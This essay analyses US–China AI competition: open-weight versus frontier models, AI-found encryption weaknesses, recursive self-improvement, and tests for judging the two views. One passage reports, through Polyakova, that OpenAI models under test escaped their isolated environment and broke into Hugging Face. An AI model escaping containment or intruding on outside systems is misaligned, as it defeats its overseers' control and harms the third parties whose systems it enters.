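In the CSIS analysis *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Jason Hsu, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, explains how that might happen through chips in *America’s AI Debate Keeps Returning to the Same Key Question*. He notes that engineers have adapted versions of DeepSeek V4 to Huawei's chips and that new Chinese models increasingly work on domestic chips from the day of release. A customer who picks the model for its price may then buy the chips that run it best, and find it expensive to switch.

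Hsu also acknowledges that America benefits if the same models run well on Nvidia's chips, and anyone with the weights can make sure they do. The argument works better where buyers can't easily get Nvidia chips, above all in China. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say one reason Beijing supports open weights is that they give domestic chipmakers a common target. Alina Polyakova of CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei could meet half of China's demand for computing power by 2028. That would make China less dependent on American chips, but Huawei would need many more chips to win customers abroad.

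Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares open models to Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that China gives away the weights, sells the products around them and gains dependent customers. The comparison is only partly right, because a phone network needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier for years, while a downloaded model keeps working without its developer. Customers would depend on China mainly for the next model or for a closed product they had bought with the current one, as with Google's services on Android.

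Developers may build their tools around Chinese models, and Chinese technical choices could then become standards that are hard to replace. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, warns that this could happen even while the United States keeps its lead at the frontier. So far, though, the closest thing to a common standard for using language models is a request format devised by OpenAI, a closed American company. DeepSeek and Moonshot both accept it so that customers can switch to their models without rewriting much software. The format spread because OpenAI had the first popular product, even though that product's weights were secret.

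Political influence is harder to measure but more plausible. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links Kimi K3's low price and strong performance to China's effort to write AI rules with developing countries through new institutions such as WAICO, an international AI organisation. American policy may have helped China, because governments that fear losing access to closed models have good reason to want open models, which they can keep. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the European Union stressed the importance of digital sovereignty after Washington's June order led Anthropic to switch off its best models. An Emirati official said it was too early to tell what such decisions would mean for the spread of American technology.

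Open models can also be used for jobs that closed ones block. Polyakova recounts that OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. The clean-up required a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and the one that worked was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai got good publicity, but it couldn't control how anyone used the downloaded model.

The evidence doesn't support some of the claims made for wide use. Open models earn their developers little, because other companies can host them too, yet an article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, predicts that the country whose models become the world's building blocks will collect the commercial returns. The influence that comes from wide use could also be short-lived. In another commentary, Hsu calls China's generosity with its best models temporary, citing the government's talks about restricting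 foreign access. Models already downloaded would still work but would soon be out of date.

### What a few months bought in cryptography

Much of the internet's security depends on cryptography built on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first, and they are keeping the methods secret. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

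*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing their progress with the administration since the summer. They had not cracked the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it. According to a New York Times report summarised in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), the flaw affects elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. Anthropic had known about it since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

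The two companies and the government gained time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to the newer standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. A company or government with hostile intentions could have spent those months secretly building an attack. If it succeeded, it could also read any traffic it had recorded earlier, which no later upgrade would protect.

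If a Chinese lab is six months behind in development and needs a model as good as the one Anthropic had in October to find the same weakness, it could do so around April 2027, possibly before the two companies have finished moving their systems. It might find the weakness sooner because it now knows there is something to find. The companies don't expect to keep the discovery to themselves for long, and they note in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

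Chinese models are already doing related work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes how researchers at universities in Finland and China reviewed 119 proposals for new Chinese data security standards. They recorded 556 security findings and credited Chinese models with helping to find 63, of which they rated 25 critical. A Z.ai model contributed to 56 of the 63. But these flaws were in experimental designs, and some were in the software. The American discoveries concern cryptography already in use, which experts had been trying to break for decades.

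The advantage could still be small. On 3 December, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A weakness that takes an impractical amount of computing power to exploit is a reason to upgrade, but it gives its discoverer little power over anyone. In that case, the extra months would only have let the discoverer start upgrading sooner.

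### Could a small lead grow?

A lead is worth much more if the leader can use it to get further ahead. *When AI Builds Itself* (engineering87, 2026) traces this idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. AI labs already practice an early form of it by using their models to write code and run experiments for the next ones.

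A simple model shows what this would do to a lag. Let C be a lab's capability, and suppose the speed at which it improves depends on how good its own models are:

dC/dt = f(C)

If two labs have the same resources and one starts L months later, the later lab follows the same path and stays L months behind. But the gap in capability is about L × f(C), the lag times the rate of progress, so it grows as research speeds up. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a six-month lag means a gap of about 7 points. If AI doubled the speed of research, the same lag would mean a gap of about 14 points.

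For the lag itself to grow, the leader needs some further advantage. It might have more chips to run automated AI researchers on, as American labs do, or it might keep its best model for its own use. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), proposed slowing things down by having the lab with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. He complained that Anthropic had chosen the opposite, which would increase the imbalance of power.

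In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert accepts that models now help to build their successors but expects friction to prevent runaway growth. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a test score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Each additional agent helps less, because agents tend to suggest similar things. Someone also has to think of tasks for them, and Lambert doubts that many people could come up with 300 or 400 useful ones a day. Managers have to decide which projects get scarce chips, and they are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of chips on their own.

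He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a share p of the work n times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

If AI does 80% of research ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times as fast, because the other 20%, waiting for experiments and choosing between ideas, would take as long as before.

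This is a good argument against a sudden explosion but a much weaker one against a growing gap. At five times the current speed, closed models would gain 70 points a year on Epoch's index. A lab six months behind would then trail by 35 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Lambert's reply to the claim that closed labs will become impossible to catch therefore holds only if the speed-up is modest or followers quickly get the same tools.

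In this March 2026 essay, he also doubted that AI would make the kind of original discovery that leads to a new approach. Since then, frontier models have solved unsolved problems in mathematics, as the NSA and two other agencies noted in a statement on 2 December. That is evidence against the idea that AI is generally unable to make discoveries. But a lab may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether a new design works, while a mathematician can check a proof without building anything. The general index also shows no clear sign yet that self-improvement is widening the lag.

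### What would make wide use worth more?

The economic benefit of an open model goes mostly to whoever uses it. An American company that runs Qwen gains as much as a Chinese company that does the same. China benefits from foreign users only through what they buy alongside the model and any influence their use brings. At home, how much of the economy uses AI matters more. If Microsoft's adoption figures are right, each Chinese user would have to gain about 1.7 times as much as each American user for the two countries to benefit equally per person.

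Wide use is worth more than a lead of months if older models are good enough for most work. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese models have about 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost. For sorting invoices or answering customers, the missing 10% may hardly matter. For wide use to be worth more, users also have to stay, and many on OpenRouter don't, as Xiaomi's sudden rise there showed. A factory that has built its machines around one model, or a government that has bought Huawei servers to run it, would find it much harder to switch.

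A lead of months matters more when a task is all-or-nothing. A model that nearly finds a flaw in a cipher is useless to an attacker, so a small difference in capability can decide who succeeds. The leader must also act on its discovery before others catch up, which is easier for a company with a few systems to fix than for a whole country. The lead also matters more if AI speeds up research. Standards and industrial data take years to produce an advantage. If research went several times as fast during those years, China's widely used models could fall too far behind to keep their users.

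The United States could try to have both the most used models and the most advanced ones. Hsu wants it to publish strong open models, make them run best on American and allied chips, and keep its lead at the frontier. China has less choice. Luong leaves open whether China's strategy is a preference or a necessity, but Cheung and Wang call its support for open weights a deliberate response to constraints, especially its shortage of computing power. If China had enough chips to compete for the frontier directly, its government might value having the most used models much less.

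## What evidence would decide between the two views?

The most useful evidence would come from developers that became more open or more closed while their chips, money and staff stayed about the same. Another month of the same rankings wouldn't help, because both sides already accept that Chinese developers publish the best open models and that American closed models lead overall. They make different predictions about what happens when a developer closes its best model or loses some of its chips. Researchers could test such predictions in at least five ways, but none has given a clear answer yet.

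### Why rankings are not enough

A lab can rise in the rankings of both open and frontier models for reasons unrelated to openness. A lab that rents ten times as many chips can train a better closed flagship and also better small models to give away. Hiring an excellent team would have the same effect, as would a government grant for a data centre on the condition that the lab publish some models. In each case the lab would rise in both rankings even if publishing did nothing for the flagship.

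Other common causes make the two rankings diverge. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines GitHub activity around four American policy decisions between 2022 and 2024, three of them restrictions on chip exports. It counts forks, the copies that programmers make of a project to work on it. After the decisions, the average language-model project gained 0.143 more forks a week from developers associated with China and 0.012 more from developers associated with the United States.

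This is only rough evidence, because Jin and colleagues guessed each developer's region from the time of day. They assigned 18 of the 24 hours to China, so they must have counted many people elsewhere as being there. But if the pattern is real, chip restrictions turned Chinese developers towards open models while making frontier models harder to train. A simple comparison of countries would then understate how much openness helps.

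A developer can publish its models because it is behind, as Baidu did when it gave up its commitment to closed models after losing ground to DeepSeek. Such a lab is further from the frontier than the closed leaders, but publishing didn't cause the gap. Comparing a lab's position before and after it publishes can instead make publishing look more helpful than it is. If a lab fell behind because of one failed training run, its next model would probably be much better whether or not it had published the last one.

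Test scores can give the false impression that the gap between two models is closing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that two models' scores tend to converge on any test with a maximum, because the better model reaches the maximum and can't score higher. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much compute adds to scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. It finds that ten times as much compute adds about 0.79 to the log-odds of a score y, defined as ln(y / (1 − y)). At that rate, a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute scores 31% when the rival scores 50%, and 90% when the rival scores 95%. The gap shrinks from 19 points to 5, although the rival still has ten times the compute.

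Readers can also mistake a comparison of countries for a comparison of open and closed models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had effectively closed, but found that the best closed model's lead over the best open one had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. The top Chinese model that March was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, according to The Next Web (2026), and ByteDance usually keeps its best models closed.

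The 2.7% American lead in the Stanford report is also hard to interpret. It comes from Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers and the votes are used to rate models much as chess players are rated. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's model had 1,464. Expressing the gap as a percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Under the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time.

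### Five tests

| Test | Data needed | Ecosystem view predicts | Compute view predicts | How it could mislead | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open model is first to a new ability and keeps its lead | Private benchmarks with pass marks set in advance, and the developer's compute | This happens repeatedly, even for developers with less compute | This is rare, and the developer has as much compute as the closed labs | A closed lab may already have the ability in an unreleased model | No clear case on a broad private test |
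| The lag shrinks after allowing for compute | Compute and private scores for similar open and closed models over several years | Open developers get more and more out of each FLOP, relative to closed ones | Their relative efficiency stays about the same | Distillation also looks like efficiency, and outsiders must estimate closed labs' compute | A gap of seven months in one 2025 comparison, against 12 predicted, but no trend |
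| Ideas from open papers appear in frontier models | A dated list of the methods in each frontier model and where they came from | The publisher's own country uses the ideas first and gains most | Closed labs adopt the ideas just as fast or already have their own | Papers and patents record what companies choose to disclose | Chinese models appear in American companies' papers but hardly ever in US patents, as Jin and colleagues found |
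| A developer's progress changes when it opens or closes | Scores and compute before and after, for that developer and similar ones | Progress at a given level of compute slows after closing and speeds up after opening | Progress at a given level of compute stays the same, but closing may pay for more chips | Developers change policy when they expect to do well or badly | Meta and Mistral changed too much else at the same time |
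| Chinese labs' pace changes after they lose access to chips | Release dates, scores and chip supplies for each lab | The lag holds fairly steady, because labs share ways to save compute | The lag grows, most of all for labs that lose the most chips | Labs can still release models they have already trained | Too early to judge the November 2026 rule |

### Being first, and staying first

A fair test needs a pass mark announced in advance. One possibility is a simulated network attack that no model has yet completed. An open model would have to complete it before any publicly available closed model, then stay ahead long enough to show that the lead wasn't just due to lucky release timing. At the recent pace of releases from OpenAI and Anthropic, holding the lead for 100 days would normally mean staying ahead of about two new closed models.

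The developer's compute matters as much as the result. If Amazon or Meta published the world's best model after the largest training run ever, the compute view would explain it easily. If Moonshot did the same with a fraction of the chips, that would be strong evidence against the compute view.

#### The State of AI Report's forecast

In October 2025 the annual *State of AI Report* forecast that within a year a Chinese lab would overtake the American labs that dominate the frontier on a major leaderboard, such as Arena (then called LMArena) or Artificial Analysis. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions*, a blog post from the time, put the chance at 40%, and the forecasting site Manifold put it at 34%. According to the post, a Chinese win was more likely on Arena because a determined developer could tune a model to please Arena's voters.

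The 2026 edition graded the forecast a hit because Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development board in July, according to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*. *Kimi K3实测* (2026), by the Chinese technology writer 老编聊科技, reports that K3 had 1,679 points, compared with 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also entered the top ten of Arena's overall ranking that month, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

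That grade is generous. Before the grading, State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had ruled out "a narrow subtask win" and required a lead to cover broad abilities and survive routine updates to the leaderboard. K3's win covered one kind of work. In mid-November the best Chinese model on the same leaderboard was Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 12th place, according to IT之家.

The State of AI Report has a third grade, "partial", for forecasts that were right in direction but missed a specific condition, and that grade would have fitted this forecast better. However, the original forecast specified only "a major leaderboard", and the forecasters were hardly lenient overall, since they gave themselves two hits out of ten that year. The same edition, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

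IT之家 reported that by late November Kimi K3 ranked 22nd overall, the highest of any Chinese model, with 1,488 points to 1,527 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The 39-point gap was the same as in March. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model on Artificial Analysis's index, ranked seven places below its predecessor, although differences this small may be due to chance.

Even a lasting Chinese lead in the overall ranking would not have settled whether leadership in open models leads to leadership at the frontier. The forecast was about Chinese labs, so a closed model from ByteDance could have fulfilled it.

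### Allowing for compute

Mertens and colleagues have come closest to running the second test. They used 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025 to fit the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, C is training compute, and β is the 0.79 mentioned earlier. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures how well one developer does given its compute. A developer term of d has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(d/β).

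By this measure, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of each FLOP as small developers did. The same calculation gives about 5 for Meta, 7 for Qwen, 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia scored far higher, at about 60 each, perhaps because most of their models were small. The figures show no clear advantage for open or closed developers. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are especially uncertain, with standard errors nearly as large as the estimates themselves.

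The main result from Mertens and colleagues favours the compute view, since compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. But they left out reasoning models, with which Chinese labs have done well, and they had to use outside estimates of closed models' compute.

Like the earlier comparison of Chinese labs, their method can't measure how much openness contributed to progress that everyone shares. That progress made compute 7.5 times as productive over the period, but any part of it that came from open papers appears in the period term rather than the publisher's own term.

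A trend would be more informative than a single estimate. In the earlier comparison with GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking seemed to get about 3.4 times as much out of each FLOP. If that factor rose to 5 and then 8 for later pairs of models, the ecosystem view would look much stronger, unless distillation had also increased. If it stayed near 3, Chinese developers would seem to be gaining little extra efficiency from their models' growing popularity.

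### Following ideas

The third test depends on information that closed labs keep secret. Researchers can count how often companies mention a model, but those counts measure use, not where the ideas in a frontier model came from. Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies often mention Qwen and DeepSeek in their papers. US patents often name Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never the Chinese models. Jin and colleagues think lawyers and political risk keep the Chinese names out of patents. It's also possible that American companies test these models in research but use them much less in products.

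The timing of adoption would be better evidence than the number of mentions, because openness gives the publisher's country an advantage only if its labs adopt new methods before foreign labs do. Closed labs could show an outside auditor when they adopted each method, without publishing the details.

Some evidence already exists. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese open releases with 1,792 models that the community had made from them. The best community versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, so outsiders do improve published models. The advantage was largest for small models and narrowed as the models got bigger, which counts against the claim that community work helps at the frontier. The advantage may also be partly luck, since the best of many modified models will often beat the original by chance.

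### After the chip rule

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres should affect some Chinese labs much more than others. Researchers could compare labs that rent many chips abroad, such as Moonshot, with labs that have enough at home. On the compute view, the labs that lose the most computing power should slow down the most. On the ecosystem view, methods shared by other Chinese labs should make up for at least part of the loss.

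The first few months will provide very little evidence either way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a lab from publishing one it has already trained. Existing data centres also have until February to get a licence, so the first flagship models trained fully under the rule probably won't appear before the summer of 2027.

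Even if the open labs fell no further behind the frontier, openness might not be the reason. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research on saving compute grew relative to American research after the chip controls of October 2022, and a closed lab short of chips has the same reason to save compute. ByteDance would be a useful closed lab to compare. If it lost a similar share of its chips and slowed down no more than the open labs, openness would not have visibly protected them.

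### What happens when a lab closes its flagship?

Nagle studied France's open-source rule with a before-and-after comparison that included a control group. The same method can estimate the effect of closing a model, but no published study seems to have used it for a flagship AI model. The scores and compute figures below are invented to show the method, but the effect of compute, 0.79 for each tenfold increase, comes from Mertens and colleagues.

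One useful comparison would start with a lab that releases its flagship model openly one year and keeps the next one closed. Its progress could be compared with that of four labs that continued to release their models openly and that, before the change, were about as capable and improving at about the same rate. All five labs' models would be tested on the same private benchmark.

| | Lab A | Control labs, average |
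|---|---|---|
| Score before | 50% | 45% |
| Score a year later | 75% | 65% |
| Log-odds before | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Log-odds a year later | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Increase in training compute | 10 times | 3 times |
| Part of the change due to compute | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Remaining change | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Lab A improved by 1.10, but the control labs show that it would probably have improved by 0.82 anyway. The estimated total effect of closing is

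1.10 − 0.82 = +0.28

Without closing, Lab A would have been expected to score about 69%, so closing appears to have added six percentage points.

After allowing for compute, the result changes direction:

0.31 − 0.44 = −0.13

This is equivalent to multiplying Lab A's compute by 10^(−0.13/0.79), or about 0.68. Moving away from open models therefore had the same effect as losing roughly a third of its compute.

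Both results could be true. If Lab A bought the extra chips with revenue it earned by closing its models, then closing them brought it nearer the frontier overall, which is consistent with the compute view. It also lost some efficiency, which is consistent with the ecosystem view. A study would need to report both figures to show the full effect of closing.

The calculation assumes that Lab A and the control labs would have followed similar paths if none had closed. Researchers can check this by repeating the calculation for the year before Lab A closed. If Lab A's remaining change was already 0.13 smaller than the control labs' in that year, closing did not cause the difference. They should also start the calculation from the date Lab A decided to close, because a lab may close when it knows that its next model is unusually good.

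Lab A's closing may also affect the control labs. They lose access to its weights and perhaps its papers, while Lab A can still read theirs. If this slows the control labs down, Lab A will look better by comparison, and the study will underestimate the damage closing does to everyone.

One case would be far too little evidence to decide between the two views. Mertens and colleagues found that models from the same developer differ in efficiency by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. If flagships varied that much, the estimate of +0.28 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to +1.8, and detecting an effect as small as −0.13 would take more than 100 independent closings. Flagships probably vary less, since developers take more care over them, but even with a third of the variation it would take about 15 closings.

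So few developers have trained near the frontier that researchers may never have 15 suitable cases. They could add labs that moved in the other direction, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which Jin and colleagues say went from mixed releases to a more open strategy. Smaller models would provide many more cases but weaker evidence about the frontier.

Studying individual labs that stop releasing open models also can't show what a country gains when all its labs share. Measuring that would require many labs to change policy together, as they might if Beijing restricted open releases. But then the labs best suited to be the control group would also be changing policy.
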